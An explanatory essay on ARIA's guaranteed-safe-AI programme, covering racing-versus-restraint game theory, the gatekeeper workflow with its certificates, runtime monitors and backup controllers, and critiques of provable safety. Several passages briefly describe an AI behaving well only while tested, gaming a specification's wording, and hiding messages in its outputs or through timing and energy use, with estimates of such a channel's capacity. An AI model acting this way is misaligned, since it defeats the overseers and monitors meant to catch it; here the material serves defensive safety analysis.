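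The assumption that each player chooses once is even less realistic, because real developers can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that set their speed continuously, from a complete pause to an all-out race. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In most versions of the model, the risk grows as that firm moves further above the threshold.

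They compare racing with "pacing", in which the leader pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when it is high. In between, both are possible, much as in Dalrymple's Stag Hunt. Here restraint no longer requires a ten-year promise, because a firm can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again if necessary. The prospect of a future race can give both firms a reason to hold back now.

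This supports Dalrymple's general idea more than his particular route. Faster progress on safety makes pacing an equilibrium over a wider range of conditions, so research of the kind ARIA funds would help. But even if safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can, racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is low enough. Secrecy also weakens restraint, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before the other firm notices.

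The model also leaves out when powerful AI will arrive. Dalrymple counted lost income from the start of the wait, as though unrestricted AI could deliver its full value immediately. If it were still five years away, a 13-year safe route would forgo only eight years of that value, and restraint would be easier to accept. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the more value the safe route forgoes and the less time developers have to reach an agreement before someone has a superhuman system.

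In a related objection under the LessWrong post, a commenter called Roko argued that less-safe AI systems, not human researchers, would most likely create the very safe ones. Roko therefore thought people should build highly capable AI and steer it towards a safer next generation, probably without proofs. Another commenter answered that the plan already allowed weaker AI to help, and asked how anyone would know they had succeeded without a proof. A further worry was that AI trained on human approval would learn to produce plans that merely look good. These replies are a fair defence of using proofs, but they don't solve the problem of timing. If the capable systems come first, developers will already have made the choice that Dalrymple wanted to influence.

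### The retreat from an international agreement

ARIA no longer relies on this argument. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". She gave no reasons and referred readers to ARIA's November 2025 interview with Dalrymple, in which he discussed the speed of AI progress and the need to protect critical computer systems but did not mention an international agreement. ARIA has therefore given very little public explanation for dropping its most ambitious aim, although faster progress would be a sufficient reason under the model's assumptions.

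The new aim of making society more resilient keeps one part of Dalrymple's original aim, which was to use guaranteed systems to protect society against rogue AI. He had expected developers to restrain themselves while that protection was being built, but verified software can protect a hospital or a power grid even if no AI company agrees to restraint. It has some value even if only one country adopts it, whereas a player in Dalrymple's game who holds back alone gets a payoff of 0.08.

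The programme's remaining attempt to change minds is what Ammann calls "discursive impact". She hopes that working systems with quantitative guarantees will shift what safety researchers, engineers and standards bodies believe is achievable. She expects this influence to build slowly and no longer ties it to a new equilibrium among AI developers.

Four months later, some of those developers began calling for restraint anyway. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, leaders of other American AI companies soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. By the end of the month President Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal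 controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

These companies began discussing restraint before anyone had demonstrated a gatekeeper, so the discussion did not need the scientific consensus that Dalrymple hoped to create. However, the accord is voluntary and American, and it covers how companies govern themselves. Ammann's judgement was about an international agreement to use AI only behind a gatekeeper, and nothing the companies signed in September commits them to one.

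## How the gatekeeper method is meant to work

Tests give poor evidence about rare failures. To be 95% confident that an AI system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, and the result would cover only uses that resemble the trials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of self-driving cars. A million safe test miles suggest a low failure rate, but other drivers may drive more aggressively once they are used to the cars. It also notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. An AI system that recognised a test could also behave well only while the test lasted.

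In symbols, the bound that Dalrymple wanted instead is:

for every starting condition C in a family I: P(the system behaves unsafely, starting from C) ≤ p%

A test estimates an average over the situations people thought to try, so the result can look good even if one situation is disastrous. Dalrymple's bound has to hold even in the worst situation in the family. Trials can't cover every situation in an infinite family, so the bound has to be proved.

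In a hypothetical example, a battery next to a hospital can store 14 megawatt-hours (MWh). An AI controller uses it to buy and sell electricity every half-hour, which helps balance the grid and earns money. The hospital relies on the battery during power cuts and needs it to hold more than 4 MWh when a cut begins. If the controller has sold too much by then, patients could die.

### Writing the world model

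Developers would start with several copies of a frontier AI model and train them further for different jobs. Some copies would help people write the world model. Dalrymple wanted to keep these assistants at roughly human-level ability, while the AI that searches for proofs and the AI that ends up in control could be far more capable. The assistants would extract equations from scientific papers, measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, and probabilities from sensor records. Human experts would review every change, much as programmers review changes to a shared program. They couldn't skip this step, because any later proof would rely on the world model's assumptions.

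A world model has a state, the quantities that describe the system at one moment, and dynamics, the rules by which the state changes. The battery's state is its charge. In each half-hour, the charge rises or falls by a net 1 MWh after all trading, and the controller sells any energy the battery has no room for.

The charge rises or falls partly by chance, which a model can express as a probability. But the engineers may not know that probability, because it depends on the weather and on what other traders do. They might know only that the chance of a fall is at most 20%. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could express both kinds, so that a proof would have to hold for every probability in the range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes treating human behaviour the same way, with a model that lists what people might do without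 guessing how likely each action is. The system has to be safe whichever action they choose.

Developing the modelling language was a large part of the research. Dalrymple listed existing modelling languages to unify, from differential equations to the kind of probabilistic programs that large language models amount to. He wanted models from different fields to fit together, so that a lockdown in a model of an epidemic would change the demand for electricity in a model of the grid. ARIA says in its description of its funded projects that it asked the theory teams for a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages.

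### Stating how much harm is acceptable

Next, the people with a stake in the system agree on a specification. Dalrymple gave this example in the first thesis, here in slightly simplified notation:

E over ω ∼ Ω [ there is a person v such that Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController)(ω) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

There must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

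| Term | Meaning | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| ω ∼ Ω | One random draw of everything the AI does not control | One possible day of weather, demand and power cuts |
| WorldModel(AIController)(ω) | What happens on that draw with the AI in control | The battery trades all day |
| WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω) | What happens on the same draw if the AI does nothing | The battery stays full and idle |
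| Harmed(v) | Person v comes to harm | A patient loses life support |
| E[…] < 10⁻⁴ | The bracketed statement is true with a probability below 1 in 10,000 | |

The formula uses the same ω on both sides, so the same chance events occur in both cases. If a flood destroys the hospital, patients are harmed whether or not the AI trades, so the formula does not count them. It does count patients harmed in a power cut because the AI had sold the battery's charge. The formula does not subtract benefits from harm, so a controller that saved ten people and killed an eleventh on the same draw would still add to the total.

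Unlike the reward that developers usually train an AI to maximise, a specification can also be satisfied completely. Once the risk is below the limit, the controller gains nothing by taking extreme measures to reduce it further.

The example has weaknesses as a safety standard. A controller that never acts satisfies it perfectly, so the workflow needs a separate specification of success at the task, which Dalrymple included. Dependence on the AI creates a harder problem. If the AI runs an entire grid and no human operators are left to step in, doing nothing means a blackout. Much of the harm from the AI's mistakes would also have happened if it had done nothing, so the formula would not count it.

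An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines harm in a way that could avoid this. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level of welfare and a different action would have led to a better outcome. For a power grid, the default could be the service that today's operators provide. But somebody has to choose the default, and a company and a regulator may well disagree about it. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple cited related work on harm by Joseph Halpern, one of the paper's authors.

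The formula also does not specify the period that the risk limit covers, so stakeholders would have to agree on the period as well as the number. If the limit is 10⁻⁴ a day, a system that runs at that limit every day has about a 3.6% chance of causing harm within a year. A limit of 10⁻⁴ a year would require a daily risk of less than 3 in 10 million.

### Training a controller and proving it safe

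Developers then train the controller, usually a neural network, by trial and error inside the world model. They also try to make the controller easy to verify, for instance by removing parts of the network that contribute little. If a verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, developers can add that situation to the training data. During training, they can also block actions that the verifier would reject, a method called shielding.

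Meanwhile, another AI searches for a certificate. One type that Dalrymple listed relies on supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than their present value. A gambler's money is an example if every bet is fair or unfavourable. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) used supermartingales that never fall below zero to certify that a controller reaches a target while avoiding danger.

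The same idea can give an upper limit on the probability of a disaster, as Abate, Edwards and colleagues showed in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023). The certificate is a formula that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every disastrous state, and does not rise on average from any other state. The chance of ever reaching a disaster is then no greater than the score of the starting state.

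To see why, suppose the score starts at 0.01 and stays fixed once a disaster has happened. Its average can never rise above 0.01. The score is at least 1 whenever a disaster happens, so if disasters happened in more than 1% of cases, the average would be above 0.01.

For the battery, a suitable score is

V(charge) = (1/4)^(charge − 4)

The score is 1 at 4 MWh, where the hospital is in danger, and each extra MWh divides it by four. At 11 MWh it is 1/16,384. If the charge rises to 12 MWh, the score drops to 1/65,536, and if it falls to 10 MWh, the score climbs to 1/4,096. With a 20% chance of a fall, the average after one half-hour is

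0.8 × 1/65,536 + 0.2 × 1/4,096 = 1/16,384

which is exactly where it started. If the chance of a fall is lower than 20%, the average goes down. The same algebra works for every charge between 4 and 13 MWh, including all the fractions, so one short calculation covers infinitely many starting conditions and every probability that the engineers consider possible.

It fails near full charge, because a full battery can't gain another 1 MWh. At 14 MWh, the charge either stays the same or falls, so the average score rises slightly, by at most 0.6 × (1/4)^10. The simplest fix is to add that amount to the bound for each half-hour the guarantee covers. Over a day's 48 half-hours, this adds 0.27 in 10,000.

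| Charge at the start | Danger score, per 10,000 | Bound on the day's risk, per 10,000 | Below the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 MWh | 0.01 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 12 MWh | 0.15 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 11 MWh | 0.61 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 10 MWh | 2.44 | 2.72 | No |

The checker would accept a certificate for every starting charge of 11 MWh or more and reject a claim that included 10 MWh. The bound is cautious because it adds the correction for a full battery even when the battery isn't full, and because patients come to harm only if there is also a power cut. But the guarantee expires, because if the chance of a fall stays at 20%, a battery that trades forever will eventually run down by chance. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple asked for guarantees over a limited period, and the operators of this battery would have to renew theirs every day.

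### Finding certificates and checking them

A person can guess the battery's danger score, but a system with many interacting parts needs a much more complicated one, so researchers train a second neural network to produce it. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a loop in which a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier tests whether it is valid. This method could consistently verify that neural controllers would reach a target and avoid danger with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

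The verifier can't just test the score at a few thousand points, because the score might go wrong between them. Badings and colleagues used a limit on how quickly the score can change from one state to the next, and their main contribution was a way to calculate tighter limits. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) describes a method that instead calculates the range of values a network can produce for a whole box of states at once. In one example, a neural controller has to keep a pendulum upright while random forces disturb it. This is a real advance on the battery formula, but a pendulum is a very small system compared with a power grid.

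Besides supermartingales, Dalrymple listed barrier certificates, which show that a system can never cross from safe states into unsafe ones, and logical proofs from automated solvers. He wanted one certificate language to support as many types as possible, so that the AI could use whatever argument worked.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the trusted checker for formal proofs at a few hundred lines of code. If the checker rejected an attempt, the programme's software would return a counterexample or an error message for the AI to learn from. If a system passed, a group representing the people affected would decide whether to use it, since a proof of low risk doesn't settle whether the benefits are worth that risk.

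### When the world departs from the model

The battery's certificate depends on the charge having at most a 20% chance of falling. If the true chance were 25%, the risk of a battery with unlimited capacity ever running down from 11 MWh to 4 MWh would be 1 in 2,187 instead of 1 in 16,384. The certificate would still be a correct proof about the model, but the hospital would face more than seven times the risk.

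Even a small chance of such an error matters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how to account for it. If a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is certain to be safe in the model has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being safe in reality over n steps. An ε of one in a million per half-hour would add 0.48 in 10,000 to the battery's daily risk. Starting from 11 MWh, the total would rise from 0.89 to 1.37 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit. Critics of the whole approach question whether anyone can know a physical system that well.

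Dalrymple therefore wanted a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model predicts. If the battery's charge fell in 20 of the 48 half-hours in a day, for example, the monitor should raise an alarm, because the model allows that only about once in 2,000 days. A backup controller would then take over. It would perform worse than the AI but have stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. The battery's backup could stop trading and keep the remaining charge for the hospital.

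A good backup can also remove the need to verify the main controller. Before each trade, a program could check that the worst result would still leave more than 4 MWh in the battery. It would allow a trade at 5.5 MWh and refuse one at 4.8 MWh, regardless of the neural network's output. In the model, the battery would then never run down. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), and Dalrymple cited their design in the thesis.

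In their design, a decision program always stores a sequence of commands that it has checked would keep the system safe indefinitely. It replaces the stored sequence only with another that passes the same check. If the check fails or takes too long, the system follows the stored sequence. By induction, the system stays safe at every step even if both the main controller and the program that proposes backup plans are faulty. The researchers applied the design to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands, and it prevented collisions.

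The theorem holds only if the model is accurate, the decision program is correct and there is a safe plan to start from. For a battery, the safe plan is easy because it can stop trading. A self-driving car can't safely switch off at full speed, and an operator who stopped controlling a national grid would cause the disaster the controller is meant to prevent.

The closest real counterpart to the invented battery is a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) let a neural network control the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in response to changes in power. They proved only the backup safe, using a barrier certificate, which is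 a function that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall from positive to negative while the backup is in charge.

Every 3.2 milliseconds, a switch predicted the function's next value under the network's proposed action and subtracted the largest possible error. If the result was zero or less, the backup took over. To test whether the backup would take over too early, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the switch acted after 127.4 steps, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have become unsafe at 130.2 steps.

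The battery in the experiment also operated very differently from one that trades all day. The researchers kept it discharging for the whole of each ten-second run, because a charging battery follows different equations and their method could not yet handle the change. They derived the proof from a simplified model whose voltages differed by at most 0.21% from those of a detailed simulator, but this comparison did not involve a physical grid.

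Ammann kept much of this design when she rewrote the thesis in 2026. She still compares harm with what would happen if the AI did nothing, and still leaves the search for neural certificates to AI. For physical systems, she describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, with one certificate covering all three.

### Graded levels of guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the method in a general framework. Its seventeen authors include Joar Skalse, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Dalrymple, Bengio and Ammann. They define a guaranteed safe AI system by four objects:

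- a policy π, which chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions;
- a world model m, which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next;
- a specification ψ, which gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1;
- a verifier V, which calculates or estimates that value.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a range society has decided to permit. For the battery, π is the trading controller, m contains the 20% limit, and ψ is the probability of harm. The model returns a set of distributions instead of one because of Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be captured by a single probability distribution.

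The framework does not require anyone to understand the policy. An alternative would be to work out how the neural network makes its decisions and prove something about those directly. The paper argues that the world may be easier to describe than the policy, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. This is persuasive for chess, where the rules cover everything that can happen, but less clearly so for a hospital or an economy. The paper accepts that which is easier to describe may differ from one field to another.

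"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from 0 to 5 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Dalrymple used these scales in the revised thesis to set goals for the machine-learning area.

| World-model level | What it involves | Programme's target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model | |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | |
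| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, tested against models by human scientists | Yes |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Yes |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Yes |
| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | |

| Verifier level | What it provides | Programme's target |
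|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing quantitative, or ordinary tests | |
| 3–5 | Increasingly thorough automated tests | |
| 6 | An estimate that would become correct if the calculation ran forever | For general reasoning about the model |
| 7 | The same, with a deliberate search for the worst cases | For safety guarantees |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on the error after a finite time | For safety guarantees |
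| 9 | An upper bound on the risk that is certain to hold in the model | For safety guarantees |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read | |

A third scale, from 0 to 7, covers specifications. At level 2, an AI that nobody can inspect interprets instructions in ordinary language. At level 3, people write rules by hand for a narrow property, such as a minimum charge. At level 4, the rules are in formal logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of concepts that are hard to define. At level 7, the specification contains everything that people might want in any situation. The battery example would score 3 for its model if experts had audited it, 3 for its specification and 10 for its proof. A system can therefore score highly for its proof even if its specification covers only a very narrow idea of safety.

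Dalrymple relaxed his original demand for sound bounds when he accepted level 7. The paper says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. When an operator has to make a decision using a level 7 estimate, nobody knows how wrong the estimate might be. A controller that passes at this level has survived an intensive search for failures, which is closer to excellent red-teaming than to the bound Dalrymple first asked for.

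He proposed a way to make such estimates harder to fake. A developer would publish a record of the calculation, and a checker would confirm that the calculation was valid and used random numbers from a public source. This would stop the developer from choosing random numbers that gave a convenient answer, though the estimate could still be wrong.

### The three doubts

The programme's three areas were Dalrymple's answers to three doubts about this method: that nobody can specify safety, that a verified AI could not compete, and that nobody would adopt one.

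The battery shows that people can specify safety formally when the danger is narrow. It can also be easier to specify safety for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision precisely even if they can't define what it means for a car's camera to recognise every pedestrian correctly.

The doubt about specification is much stronger for general-purpose AI. To specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, somebody would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of how people use advice. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work in ordinary use but fail when a capable AI searches for ways to follow its wording while still giving harmful advice. A tool that worked well for grids would not solve this problem.

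To show that a verified AI could compete, the controller from the machine-learning area would have to beat uncertified rivals both in normal conditions and when things went wrong.

Damare and colleagues had provided some encouraging evidence on a small scale. With only the solar panels connected, their neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. The system never switched to the backup in the 100 runs, so the protection did not reduce performance. But the researchers compared the network with a conventional controller, which is easier to beat than the best AI a developer could train without considering verification. They also needed a proof only for the simple backup, whereas Dalrymple wanted methods that could certify the learned controller too.

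*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds an economic argument. A developer has to pay for a full set of tests for each new AI system, but can reuse a specification and a verification method. The tenth verified controller might therefore cost much less than the first. This depends on the surroundings staying much the same, since a new hospital or a different grid would need at least some new modelling.

Dalrymple took the doubt about adoption seriously, and wrote that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives.

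He chose conditions for the applications area that would give the method a good chance of working. A suitable field would have well-understood science, adequate measurements and behaviour that stays predictable after small disturbances. It would also have existing controllers for comparison, potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and users who were reluctant to adopt AI because they couldn't rely on it. Grid balancing fits this description fairly well. The method would face a much harder test in a company that already trusts ordinary AI, or in a field where scientists disagree about how the system works.

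## Whether mathematical guarantees can cover the physical world

The boldest claims about provable safety came from outside ARIA. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. They imagined DNA synthesis machines and drones that would not operate without a proof of safety. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

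Dalrymple promised only a limit on the probability of harm within a model. Tegmark and Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with him, made a stronger proposal. Critics tend to answer both proposals at once, so some of their objections count only against the stronger one.

The most detailed critique is Dickson's LessWrong post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds made a shorter case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, and he had turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answered both critics in early 2025.

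### A proof about a model

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's engineers used formal verification to check its landing computer for design errors. Dickson points out that the engineers proved nothing about the landing itself, and that a short circuit could still have ended the mission. About half of Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would only reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

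Dickson also accused the field of expecting failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lets the specification include a probability of harm. This reply answers the charge against Dalrymple, but it defends Tegmark's talk much less well.

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be true without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50" may be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. If a model allows everything the real system might do, plus some things it never would, then a safety proof about the model also holds for the system. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation.

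The logic is right, but cautious assumptions weaken the guarantee. For the hospital battery, a 20% limit on the chance of a fall in charge gave a risk of about 1 in 16,000 from 11 MWh, before the correction for a full battery. If engineers knew only that the chance was at most 40%, the same kind of certificate would give a risk of about 1 in 17. At 50%, it would give no limit. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind could yield useful bounds. He described the whole agenda as "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and ARIA and others were already funding projects to test it.

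One of Ammann's own examples shows how much remains to be done. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball. The engineers approximated this contact with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most people. Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot's success is good evidence that a simple model can support skilled behaviour, but a guarantee requires such a limit.

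*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers two more general defences. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a formal model at least means writing them down where others can criticise them. This is a strong argument for building models, though it doesn't make any particular bound believable. The other is that an AI could carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model. This defence seems weaker, because an attacker needs just one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every situation in the family.

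In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro gave the example of bridges, which engineers build from equations and design rules and which rarely fall down. The historical record supports him. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. A critic replied that design rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. A gatekeeper faces this harder problem because its purpose is to make use of an AI that nobody trusts.

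The programme's second line of defence is the runtime monitor. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection overlooks the fact that the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. A more serious limitation is that the monitor must raise the alarm before the damage occurs, because some damage, such as the release of a virus from a laboratory, cannot be undone.

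### People and viruses

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that a model of human behaviour could hardly be both accurate and understandable, and that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It therefore treats people's choices as Knightian uncertainty, without assigning them probabilities. Ammann concedes that the approach is better suited to problems where individual differences average out, such as a city's demand for electricity, than to problems that depend on what one person does. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

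This is awkward because she also wants the method to contain AI systems that could manipulate their users. A commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. Ammann's post offers a partial answer, meant for the related problem of an AI hiding messages in its solutions. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can either give that solution or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so she would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has. A grid controller that could choose among 1,024 acceptable schedules every half-hour would convey 10 bits with each choice, or 480 bits a day, enough for a 60-character message. Another commenter noted that an AI might also leak information through how long it took to answer or how much energy it used.

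The sharpest exchange was about biology. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

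Ammann replied that scientists could show that a virus can't infect people without predicting the whole illness. They could check each protein the virus encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. Each check would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. Because the test is cautious, it would wrongly block some useful gene therapies. It would be much easier than simulating a body, but Ammann says that the larger defence system she builds on it is still too hard for current technology. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, in which somebody uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

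Omohundro's answer was to avoid the biology by having a safety board keep a list of permitted sequences. The proof would show only that the machine refuses any sequence not on the list. That is a realistic engineering goal, and it would stop a rogue AI from ordering an unlisted virus. But the judgement that a sequence is safe for humans would then come from the board rather than from a proof.

### Measurements that nobody can make

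Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the system it describes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. Dickson objected that collecting such data is often the most expensive part of modelling. In 2024, Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, in 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, an entire brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. One of the researchers thought a complete map was unlikely within the next few decades.

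Ammann and Omohundro answered that a bound doesn't need complete data. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys

m d²x/dt² = −kx

where m is the mass, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. Without friction, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, v being the speed. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). An engineer who knows only an upper limit on the energy therefore has a limit on the movement for all time, without knowing where the weight started or simulating its path.

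The danger scores in the previous section work in a similar way, so this reply succeeds where such a quantity exists. The critic he was answering doubted that anyone would find one for a complex system built from neural networks. Small errors also grow quickly in chaotic systems. An error that doubles every hour is about a million times larger after 20 hours, and a bound that allows for it soon includes almost every possible outcome. Shorter guarantees help, as Ammann says, if operators can renew them or switch to something safe when they expire.

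### Harm that resists definition

A programmer can, with effort, prove that a program meets its specification, but proving that it causes no harm elsewhere is much harder. A commenter under Dickson's post gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to an old database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. The proof would have to cover every system the program might contact, including each one's undiscovered faults.

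Hatfield-Dodds set a similar exercise under another post, asking what specification for a biology laboratory would block dangerous outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. A commenter who had worked on cryptography recalled that cryptographers took decades to define much simpler ideas of security. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, says nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of everything one doesn't know.

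Ammann responds by proposing less demanding specifications. Engineers can list the states that a particular system must never enter, such as a voltage outside a certain range, and specify good performance separately. They can also require only that the system stay in states from which a backup could recover it. AI could help by finding cases that satisfy the specification but that its writers did not expect. These methods are sensible for a machine with a clear boundary, but they don't answer Dietterich, and Ammann does not claim to offer a full solution to AI risk.

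### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. A proof that treats a model's numbers as exact may also be wrong about the real system, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the chips that run AI models don't always add in the same order.

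Omohundro replied that a verifier can track a range that is certain to contain each number. He added that basic interval arithmetic can make these ranges too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the method treats the two terms as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. A commenter argued that in a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, such errors would grow until the bounds were meaningless. Omohundro thought better methods could narrow the ranges but allowed that bounding large networks might not be worth attempting.

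Theory supports some of this caution. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of the problem of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such problems quickly. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and Omohundro plans to design systems that are easy to verify.

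The two sides largely agree on frontier models. Ammann accepts that verifying their weights is intractable and says that guaranteed safe AI never depended on it. The proof needs to cover the small controller or ordinary program that the model produces instead, and progress on programs has been fast. Tegmark (2025), in another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI could write code and prove it correct in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a language designed for verification, compared with 44% in the widely used Rust and 27% in the proof language Lean.

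These results weaken the old complaint that proofs take too much skilled labour. They provide little evidence about physical systems, where someone first has to describe the surroundings. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help as much with models. Hatfield-Dodds added that explicit programs are unlikely to match machine learning at what it does best. Using a neural network with a verified switch and backup avoids that loss of performance, but only where the backup can keep the system safe.

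### Hardware, and a bet about a lock

A correct program can still fail if the hardware it runs on is faulty or compromised. Most memory chips are vulnerable to an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program changes data in memory by reading neighbouring locations in a particular pattern. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware.

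Its remedy, taken from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to build systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors that each come with a physics-based proof and reveal any tampering. For example, a device might erase its secret keys if somebody opened it. Redundancy helps too. If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses, and fail independently, both fail at once in one use out of a million. This calculation doesn't hold if they share a design fault or if an attacker can attack both.

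The proof checker is a much smaller worry, because it is short enough for several teams to write their own versions and compare the results. Dickson and Ammann both recognise that matching a proof to the right machine is harder. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication that ties a certificate to a particular system, but she agrees that buyers would also have to trust the hardware. Dickson expects that trust to require continual physical inspections, which AI companies may well refuse.

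There is now a bet on whether anyone can prove a useful fact about a physical object. In *Provably Safe AI*, a LessWrong post, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock is small and its builders know every part, so it avoids most of the difficulties with people and biology. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would build one. He also offered to bet against a proposed library of machine-learning methods with useful proven bounds. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was arguing that these projects should happen, not predicting that they would. Goldhaber staked $1,000 on the lock against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

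| Date or condition | Terms |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has a formally verified design for an unpickable lock, or if its makers have built fewer than three matching copies |
| End of 2027 | Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed; Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds |
| Unclear result, or no credible attempts | Each gives half his stake to an agreed charity |
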